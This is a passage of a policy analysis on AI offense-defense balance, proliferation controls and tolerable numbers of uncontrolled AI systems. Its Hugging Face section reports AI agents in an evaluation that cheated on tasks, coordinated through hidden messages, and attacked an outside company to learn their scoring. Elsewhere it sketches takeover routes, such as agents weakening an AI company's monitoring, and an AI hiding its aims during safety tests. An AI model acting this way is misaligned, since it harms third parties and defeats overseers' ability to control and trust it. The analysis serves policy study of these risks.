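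This is a fair objection to any story in which only the attacker benefits from faster technology. But the objection requires the second-strongest AI to be on the defenders' side, and in the scenario the leading American and Chinese systems are both hostile. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, challenged Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, to write out how the defense would succeed after those systems had won the trust of political and business leaders. He predicted that Buterin would struggle with details such as how anyone would build tools to resist the systems' persuasion.

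North Korea's government could kill millions of people despite its poverty, and a major reason it does not is that it wants to survive. The North Korean example is therefore evidence for deterrence as much as for relative power, and deterrence may not work on an uncontrolled AI.

### Byrnes's reply

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argued against relying on well-behaved AI for that defense. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

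He starts by claiming that uncontrolled systems will exist even if controlling AI turns out to be technically easy. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he lists reasons why someone would build an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly. Some people will want to win a war or make a fortune and think such an AI is the best way to do it. Others will consider it unethical to build AI with no aspirations of its own, trust a safeguard that does not work, or want to see what happens.

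Attack may be inherently easier than defense. Byrnes was especially concerned with early, all-out attacks that would set off a nuclear war, according to Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). Such an attacker would not need more power than the defenders, because the defenders' own weapons would do the damage. Barak's ratio of resources gives little protection in that case.

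Byrnes then argues that people may not trust their defensive AI enough to let it act. This caution can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attempted catastrophic attack. A defensive AI that needs human approval for every action stops 60 percent of attempts, and one that can act freely stops 95 percent. Letting the AI act freely lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.4 percent to 0.05 percent, so it is worth doing only if the chance that the freed AI itself causes a similar catastrophe is below 0.35 percent a year. Barak himself wrote that nobody yet knew how to make AI follow its instructions with arbitrarily high reliability.

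Careful actors also accept limits that others ignore. Defenders might be able to stop an AI that is spreading through hacked computers by breaking into the same computers and deleting it, but this would be a crime in most countries. Owners of well-behaved systems will also use much of their computing power for ordinary business rather than defense.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He saw only extreme options left: governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, people could hand defense to a friendly AI they could not correct, or the world could build an enormous defensive system after a catastrophe. He thought all of them unlikely to happen or to go well. A year later he described himself as pessimistic but uncertain, and said that reasonable people could disagree. But he rejected an estimate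 by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose that put the risk of extinction from AI at only 1 percent.

Herd reached a similar conclusion while assuming that AI systems reliably obey their owners. As more people acquire AI that can improve itself, one of them may order it to hide, build up its strength and attack first. More ethical owners would hesitate to do the same, so the least ethical owner would have the advantage. Herd thought the world could survive a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

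A commenter objected that if the first attack can win, moving early to stop anyone else from building such an AI should also work. Herd agreed that the same abilities would make both possible, but worried that responsible owners would wait too long. This part of his argument depends on an attacker being able to grow in secret, which is much easier for software than for a robot army that needs mines and factories.

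### The balance in each domain

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), published by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines the argument domain by domain. It asks whether AI under human control could stop a similarly capable AI that is able to take over the world. It describes its ratings as speculative.

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | What defensive AI could add | Main uncertainty |
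|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Faster detection, vaccines that spread between people | Whether detection can keep up, and whether people would accept such vaccines |
| Computer security | Attackers, moderately | Automatic repairs, mathematical proofs that software is secure | How quickly defenders adopt them |
| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Tools that check claims | Whether the truth tends to win |
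| Persuading individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that detect manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical conflict | Depends on the situation | Better surveillance, stronger infrastructure | New weapons, and the speed of response |
| Earning money | Uncertain | Well-behaved AI that takes the available work | How much money a hostile AI would need |

The last domain is unusual because the defense is ordinary competition. If well-behaved systems do most of the profitable work, a hostile one has fewer ways to pay for servers and helpers. But competition doesn't stop it from stealing money, and a takeover might not require much.

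The analysis also describes how the law limits defenders. A private AI security company could protect its clients' machines but could do little on anyone else's. An AI police force could act only within its own country and only after a crime, so it could not stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An AI army could act abroad, but would risk starting a war. Some attacking AIs would also have legal owners who wanted them to take over and could refuse permission to shut them down.

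These limits are real, but they can change. In 2021 a US court let the FBI remove attackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners first. The operation became public about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws involved, so the law can allow forceful defense, but permission may come too late. The analysis also acknowledges that law-abiding systems have advantages, including money, public credibility and help from the authorities.

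### Is one domain enough for a takeover?

The analysis proposes a "single domain theorem", which holds that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover. As worded, this is true by definition. Its importance depends on whether any single domain is sufficient, and most do not seem to be.

An AI that could break into any computer might cause enormous damage, but it would still have to keep power stations and chip factories running while people tried to shut it down. An engineered pandemic might kill most of humanity, but an AI that still depended on human workers would lose them, so it would need robots before it could rule alone. Persuasion comes closest to being sufficient, because an AI that could persuade someone who commands an army or runs an AI company could act through them in many other domains.

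In the analysis's example of a short route to takeover, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. If defenders have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping each of these four steps, about 6 percent of attempts succeed. That rate is far too high for a catastrophe, but the defense does not fail completely as soon as one part does.

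The claim is much stronger for catastrophe than for takeover, because a pandemic could kill billions of people even if the AI behind it gained nothing.

The analysis recommends several imperfect layers of defense, and illustrates them with a fictional logistics AI that hides its aims during safety tests. Network monitoring later detects unusual traffic, another system detects that the AI is using too much computing power, and human operators isolate it in time. Three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss only 0.1 percent if their failures were unrelated. But if all three relied on the same AI model and 5 percent of attacks exploited a flaw in it, they would together miss about 5 percent. Layers therefore need different models, or at least some checks that do not depend on AI.

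### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested several of these ideas. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

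More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. They did so to help the group, although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. They coordinated imperfectly and sometimes came into conflict.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI monitoring flagged the intrusion and that its AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. METR's evidence indicates that Hugging Face had cut off the attackers by July 13, about two days after the main attack began. A company much smaller than OpenAI had thus contained hundreds of agents with AI's help, although many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12 for reasons METR could not determine.

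Hugging Face's response also supports Byrnes's point about limits. The company first asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It had to switch to an open-weight model, while the attackers had no such restriction. AI companies could fix this problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders before an emergency.

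Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes how agents could secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and bring in newer models. They might eventually control an organization that governments and armies had come to depend on. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

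Her route involves several domains and would give people several chances to notice, though each success would make the next step harder to detect. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test and showed no plan for lasting power. "More than halfway" therefore seems too strong, but the scale of the agents' cooperation makes her first step much more believable.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand independent risks

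Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could still win if they outnumbered people and coordinated. It was unclear why separate systems would trust one another enough to coordinate. The July agents did so within hours, and not only with copies of themselves. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model and roughly 5 percent to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

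The formula for the tolerable number treats systems as independent, which is especially misleading when defenders can handle only a limited number of attackers at once. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1 percent chance of attacking per year, and defenders can handle 50 at once. If the systems are independent, about ten attack in an average year, and the defenders are almost never overwhelmed. If there is instead a 1 percent chance each year that a shared cause sets off all 1,000 together, the average is still ten per year, but the defenders are overwhelmed about once a century.

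When copies can communicate or share a flaw, it is therefore safer to count them as one attacker with their combined resources. This may overstate the danger, since the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI had launched. But nearly all the agents that had spent several hours on the message board joined the attack, which suggests that keeping copies from communicating could matter as much as limiting their number.

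The incident also suggests that the optimistic argument may count too many systems as defenders. The agents ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so most people would have counted them among the well-behaved systems. If well-behaved systems have 95 percent of the world's AI computing power and uncontrolled ones have 5 percent, the defenders have 19 times as much. If systems with 20 percent of the total change sides, the defenders have only 3 times as much.

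### The lead, trust and speed that defenders need

Barak's missing ratio can be written as a simple condition. Let W be the computing power of well-behaved systems and A the computing power attackers use. Owners devote a share f of W to defense, and restrictions leave a fraction u of that effort usable. If defenders need k units of effort to cancel one unit of attack, they hold their position when

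W / A ≥ k / (fu)

With k = 3, f = 0.05 and u = 0.5, well-behaved systems need 120 times as much computing power as attackers. If they devote 20 percent of it to defense instead of 5 percent, they need 30 times as much. These inputs are illustrative, and k differs greatly between domains. After the release of a contagious pathogen, for example, no realistic amount of computing power can replace masks and vaccines that nobody has made.

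A few large companies own most advanced AI chips, so well-behaved AI systems could plausibly have 100 times as much computing power as uncontrolled ones today. But that lead could disappear quickly if an uncontrolled AI took over other people's machines. If its computing power doubled every week, a response that took six weeks, like the FBI's in 2021, would leave the defenders ahead by only 1.6 to 1. Doubling their original lead would give them just one more week, whereas responding within three days would keep the lead above 70 to 1.

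Requiring human approval for every action is too slow for this, but defenders could require it for only some actions. A defensive AI could disconnect a server or suspend an account without approval, since people can reverse those actions if it makes a mistake, but would need permission to destroy data or attack machines abroad. This requires much less trust than deploying the friendly but uncorrectable AI that Byrnes considered. It would probably be enough against attacks that spread through computers over several days, but would do little against an attacker that provoked a nuclear war within hours.

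## How strict must controls on AI be under a given balance?

Controls on AI are strict enough if they leave no more uncontrolled capable systems than the tolerable number. Suppose a world without controls would have M uncontrolled systems, and a control regime prevents a share e of them. The regime suffices if

M(1 − e) ≤ N*

where N* is the tolerable number. The table assumes that a million people and groups would have an uncontrolled system if nothing stopped them.

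| Tolerable number | Share the regime must prevent | Leakage it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 100% | None |

Controls can sometimes prevent an uncontrolled system without denying people the model. For example, a hospital could run a licensed copy on guarded servers and give it up when the license ends.

### If the world can absorb 100,000 systems

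Ordinary law enforcement might achieve a 90 percent reduction. Governments could ban companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models, license organizations that need their own copies, and fine websites that host illegal ones. Police would not have to search private computers. Some thieves and hobbyists would still get copies, but the reduction could still reach 90 percent.

One leak can give many people the model, however, because the file can be copied. If each leak gives 10,000 people a working model, the world can tolerate ten leaks. A single open release that a million people download would exceed the limit tenfold. So even this fairly robust world could not allow the open release of a popular model that gives serious help in large attacks, though it could allow the release of weaker models.

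The main cost of limiting private copies falls on harmless users who want their own. Suppose a private copy is worth $2,000 a year more than access to the same model on a company's servers. A limit of 100,000 copies that excludes 900,000 people then costs $1.8 billion a year in lost benefits. Tightening the limit to ten adds only about $0.2 billion, because most people have already lost their copies. The additional cost of a very strict limit comes mostly from enforcing it.

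### If the world can absorb ten

A single public leak would exceed a limit of ten. Suppose 20 organizations hold a model's weights, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing them to thieves or a disloyal employee. The chance of at least one leak within ten years is 87 percent. To bring that chance down to 10 percent, each organization would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.05 percent. If only three organizations held the weights, a yearly risk of 0.35 percent each would be enough. A strict limit therefore gives governments a reason to allow very few holders, which concentrates power.

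The regime would also have to cover every country able to train such a model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that real enforcement would require governments to restrict open-weight models, and even access to capable models on companies' servers, through licenses that let officials decide which models anyone may release. They ask whether supporters of such controls would also stop researchers who build leading models from moving abroad.

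Nuclear weapons show that a technology can be limited to about ten holders. Only nine states have them, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and experts do not believe that any other group ever has. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this limit took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it was enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips come closest, because training a leading model takes many of them, but someone who steals a finished model needs far fewer to run it.

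Such a regime may also come too late for some models. People have already downloaded GLM 5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that can build complete exploits. If this model counts as capable and the tolerable number is ten, the world has passed the limit, and controls could only keep stronger models from adding to the risk.

### If the world can absorb none

The tolerable number of uncontrolled systems is zero when a single one poses more risk than society accepts (qs > r). If a system has a 2 percent chance per year of taking part in a catastrophic attack, and such attacks succeed 10 percent of the time, it poses a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, twice the limit used in the earlier examples.

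Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis describes an extreme form of this case, which he illustrates with his "easy nukes" thought experiment. Building a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Bostrom thinks secrecy would fail. If the US government closed every physics department, the excluded physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the answer. Scientists abroad would also discover it. Even after a ban on glass and batteries, plenty of both would remain. In his optimistic scenario, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance.

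More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilization. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

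The more harm an attack can do, the more likely it is to leave the world vulnerable even if it is hard to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

### Why Bostrom arrives at policing and world governance

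Bostrom reaches this conclusion by ruling out other responses. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die, and restricting materials does not help if they are everywhere. Stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and ruinous, though he favors avoiding particularly dangerous research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

He also expects little from reducing the number of people in the apocalyptic residual. He estimates that halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. In the simple version of the formula for the tolerable number, halving the attempt rate halves the risk, but that version applies when the risk is small. Bostrom is considering a technology whose destructiveness nobody knows in advance, so devastating civilization might take one willing person or a million. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the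 number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and a million on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 5 percent.

The remaining option is to catch attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. At a hypothetical $140 per person per year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would be necessary because an attack could begin in any country that refused to monitor its citizens.

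The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people. If the system caught 99.9 percent of 8,000 attackers, it would still miss eight. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else, that would be eight million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

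Because a crisis might leave only days to respond, Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this could make oppression more likely. A world government might also fall under the control of a harmful ideology and never allow political progress again. Bostrom does not claim that these dangers are worth accepting. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

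AI could reduce the tolerable number to zero by teaching ordinary people to make a weapon that nobody can defend against. No such weapon is known, although mirror bacteria might come close if someone learned to make them.

### Doubts about the vulnerable world

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm, and he quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend and found none. This is a good reason to doubt that the world is steadily growing more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery.

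Sandberg also noted that the heavier weapons need big support teams. A commenter replied that thieves do not pay to build the weapons they steal. The comment was about nuclear weapons, but it applies even more to AI, because training a leading model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing.

Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law". If policymakers consider unlikely disasters that stronger government might prevent, they should also consider those it might cause, and comparing the two is very hard. Bostrom had said little about the downsides of stronger government because they were already well known, but Hanson thought researchers should look for new downsides as well as new benefits.

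Others accept that the world may be vulnerable but think surveillance is not the only defense. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can identify dangerous ones before anyone invents them. This could work well for a field like mirror biology, where scientists recognized the danger early. But the map might also show attackers where to look. Szilard had the same problem, because he could not tell his colleagues why they should keep quiet without spreading the dangerous idea.

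Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalizes many of the people in that group. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but oppressive controls could increase the attempt rate. Controls that prevent 90 percent of uncontrolled systems would cut the risk by 80 percent if they doubled the attempt rate, but would not reduce it at all if they raised the rate tenfold.

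Some attacks that look unstoppable may also have cheap defenses that nobody has bought. A government that bought enough respirators, for example, might move its country from the second case to the first.

### Keeping capable AI from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that attackers have the advantage in biology and infrastructure. It warns that individuals with an AI as skilled as an expert virologist could create new pathogens, and that AI hackers could attack energy grids across a country. Societies were relatively safe while only states could carry out such attacks. The strategy therefore aims to keep the necessary AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models.

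This leaves the most capable AI with governments and a small number of companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* recognizes that one of them might use it to dominate everyone else. As a partial safeguard, it relies on rival states threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to giving its owner such power. These threats protect states from one another much better than they protect citizens from their own government.

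The premise about attackers is more convincing for biology than for infrastructure, because the evidence from 2026 does not show that criminals have learned from open models how to disable power stations.

### A government monopoly

Some writers on AI safety forums go further and argue that governments should monopolize the most capable systems. They expect advanced AI to make several very destructive weapons cheap, and doubt that all of them will have affordable defenses. Nuclear deterrence works because few actors have the bomb, and it would break down if thousands did. Policing the materials for each new weapon could be harder than restricting the AI that designs these weapons. They think the United States and China might therefore agree to prevent everyone else from building the most capable systems, while still letting the public use AI with its dangerous abilities restricted.

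The argument depends on there being at least one cheap, devastating weapon that nobody can stop. If such a weapon exists, good defenses in every other domain do not help, because the worst-defended domain determines how much proliferation the world can tolerate. The argument is much weaker if the worst weapons stay expensive or if defenders can contain their effects.

Its supporters accept an extreme concentration of power. They would limit abuse by spreading control within the government, much as many people have to cooperate before a state can use a nuclear weapon. A legislature might vote on the AI's priorities, for example. Some add that even if a few people ended up in control, AI would make goods so cheap that a little generosity could give everyone a good life. But cheap goods would not protect people from a ruler who wants to persecute them, or from one who takes away their political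 rights while keeping them comfortable.

The internal checks are more promising, but AI could weaken them. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to cooperate, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing. The order then succeeds about once in a million attempts. If AI that always obeys replaces 17 of them, the order succeeds one time in eight. To keep these checks, a government monopoly would need either people who can block orders at many points or AI systems that refuse illegal ones.

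### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for nearly the opposite policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They ask governments to reject nonproliferation, which they define as limiting the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, in favor of resilience. Resilience is society's ability to prevent and limit harm when something goes wrong. In terms of the condition above, nonproliferation reduces the number of uncontrolled systems, while resilience raises the number society can tolerate.

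In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They think it would also create single points of failure. With fewer models available, thousands of products might use the same one, and a flaw in it would affect them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on secrecy would be badly prepared if a model leaked. And if only a few companies could build the best models, only their staff would have the deep access that much safety research requires.

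Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse, because harm depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where attacks arrive, such as email filters, secure browsers and, in biology, screening of orders for dangerous materials.

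Kapoor and Narayanan's position depends on defenders benefiting at least as much as attackers from wider access. They think this is true in software, since defenders can search their own systems for flaws first, and they say restrictions would be counterproductive unless the balance changes. Evidence from 2026 supports their view for large software firms but not for organizations that install fixes slowly. In their 2026 essay, they acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at risk, and recommend helping them test and repair their systems.

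The argument is weaker in biology. They write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. But an AI that coaches a person through several difficult steps could help much more than a web page, even though the trial of mid-2025 models did not detect a significant benefit. They are right that screening and other physical safeguards work whether or not an attacker uses AI, but governments have spent too little on them.

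Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction is tempting, even when it would work less well than resilience, because a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local institutions to cooperate, and the US government is bad at this. That weakness is a reason to doubt their plan to rely on resilience, since a world that fails to build it can still tolerate only limited proliferation.

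Their position accepts the least concentration of power and the most uncontrolled systems of any discussed here. They concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to stay ready to change policy.

### Two measures from 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly tried a severe restriction. Within four days of Anthropic's release of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. The controls were meant to keep foreign nationals from using the models (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic responded to the controls by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic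 suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). By July 1 the department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

The directive did not reduce the number of uncontrolled systems, because both models ran under Anthropic's control, and it did not affect open models from China. It may have prevented some misuse by people who could get past the safeguards, but it also took the models away from customers who were using them for defense.

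It also shows how much discretion strict controls can give officials. Anthropic was already in conflict with the White House, and *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised the possibility that security was a pretext. A reported flaw in the safeguards would be a real security reason, so the timing alone does not settle the question. But a government that can shut down a product within days could use the same power against a company it dislikes, unless it has to show its evidence to a court or another independent body.

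Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, took a much milder measure in October when it removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. This makes each uncontrolled copy less dangerous but doesn't reduce the number of copies, and it affects users in every country.

Its effect depends on how many difficult tasks an attack requires. If the scores were the chances of completing each task, an attack with one such task would succeed about 10 percent less often, and the tolerable number would rise by 12 percent. If an attack required five in a row, its success rate would fall from 61 to 35 percent, and the tolerable number would rise by 74 percent. But the previous Kimi model scored only 33 percent, so each copy of the new one is still much more capable. Someone with the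 weights could also train the model on the missing material.

Narayanan and Kapoor count removing such abilities as a form of nonproliferation and object that defenders lose them too. For Kimi the loss seems modest, since an 81 percent score leaves defenders with most of the ability, but it leaves attackers with most of it as well. Neither measure would come close to a limit of ten.

### When nobody knows the balance

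Estimates of the tolerable number can differ by several orders of magnitude, so governments have to choose a regime without knowing which estimate is right. Suppose the number is equally likely to be ten (the fragile case) or 100,000 (the robust case). The average is about 50,000, but allowing that many systems would make catastrophe almost certain within a year if the true number were ten. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is held to the usual limit of 0.1 percent, the yearly risk from each system is one in 10,000 in the fragile case and one in 100 million in the robust case. The average of these risks is about one in 20,000, which allows only 20 systems. Even a 1 percent chance of the fragile case would reduce the number allowed from 100,000 to about 990.

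This is a strong argument for strict controls if the controls themselves are safe. But a regime with enough power to prevent nearly all proliferation might turn into a permanent dictatorship, which would also be a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. Let t be the yearly chance of that. The total risk is then approximately

Nqs + t

Suppose a strict regime leaves ten uncontrolled systems and has a 0.2 percent chance per year of ending in permanent dictatorship, while a looser regime leaves 1,000 and has a 0.01 percent chance.

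| Yearly risk from each system (qs) | Total risk, strict regime | Total risk, looser regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |

The looser regime is safer in the first row and far more dangerous in the second. The two regimes are equally risky when qs is about one in half a million. The choice therefore depends on t as well as on the balance, and nobody has a reliable estimate of t either. It also depends on how much people value the freedoms and benefits that strict controls take away even when no dictator appears.

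Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation altogether. They argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. Their criticism of the numbers is largely correct. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether companies may publish a dangerous model's weights, and either decision could do great harm.

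Governments can consider which mistakes they could undo. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Restrictions are sometimes easier to reverse. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, and Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action eventually removed those restrictions. A worldwide surveillance system would be much harder to dismantle, because the people who controlled it could use it against their opponents.

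This favors a short delay before releasing a model with new dangerous abilities over either immediate release or permanent surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan accept testing before release as a relatively mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. A delay is enough only if defenders can build adequate protection while it lasts. If AI made it possible to build a weapon with no workable defense, governments would have to keep the restriction in place as long as the danger lasted and find a way to limit their own power.

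## Can better defense allow looser controls over time?

Governments can loosen controls on AI over time if better defenses raise the tolerable number of uncontrolled systems faster than the actual number grows. If the actual number grows faster, controls that are strict enough today will eventually fail.

### Two rates

Suppose the world has 100 uncontrolled systems and can tolerate 1,000. The number of systems doubles every year, and better defenses double the tolerable number every two years.

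| Year | Uncontrolled systems | Tolerable number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 16,000 |

The two numbers meet after about 6.6 years, at 10,000. In general, if N systems exist now, the world can tolerate N*, and the two numbers double every d and D years, they meet after

log₂(N* / N) / (1/d − 1/D)

years. If both double every year, they never meet, and the tenfold margin lasts indefinitely. If the tolerable number doubles faster, the margin grows and controls can loosen.

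In this example, changing a rate has more effect than changing the starting point. If the world could tolerate 10,000 systems at the start instead of 1,000, the number of systems would exceed the tolerable number after about 13 years. If controls instead slowed the spread so that systems doubled every 18 months, this would happen after about 20 years. But controls can also slow defenders who want to use the same models. If the tolerable number doubled only every three years as a result, the limit would be passed after about 10 years, and the controls would have lost most of their benefit.

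For the tolerable number of systems to double every two years, the yearly risk from each one, qs, has to fall by 29 percent a year. This is harder because the systems keep improving. If better models would otherwise raise qs by 50 percent a year, defenders have to cut it by 53 percent a year to get the same 29 percent net fall.

### How fast capable systems spread

Capable AI spreads partly because reaching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. By one estimate, the computing to train it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained a total of 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

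By another estimate, the effective computing a dollar buys roughly triples each year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. Many more organizations could then afford to build one, and thieves could target the one with the weakest security.

Some people who favor early government control compare AI with cryptography. Until the 1970s, strong encryption required specialized machines or mainframes, so the US government could largely decide who had it. Academics then published their own methods, personal computers became fast enough to run them, and the government's control had collapsed by about 2000. The result was mostly good, because encryption protects people. If cheap computers had instead made codes easier to break than to make, the same loss of control would have exposed banks, state secrets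 and private messages. AI is also expensive to develop and almost free to copy, but it helps both attackers and defenders. The history is good evidence that governments struggle to contain useful software, but not that losing control of AI would be as harmless.

Falling costs also let the richest developers train stronger models, so they usually discover a dangerous ability before anyone else has it. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail them range from about two to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its combined capability index, while its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

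Tests with private questions suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The private tests may be a better guide because developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 in 2025.

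The danger can grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new tasks possible. If the lag stays at four months, people can download each dangerous ability about four months after it first appears. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) names Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open model on one independent index, a month after Moonshot published its weights.

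Downloading a model does not always give someone a usable system. Few hobbyists own the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running the earlier Kimi K3. But people can rent chips, and smaller models keep improving. The UK institute estimated that a long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices for processing the same amount of text, so they do not show what it would cost to achieve the same result. Nobody has measured how fast the number of uncontrolled capable systems is growing, but all of this evidence suggests that it is growing quickly.

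### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes preparing during the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that AI could make very harmful attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous models.

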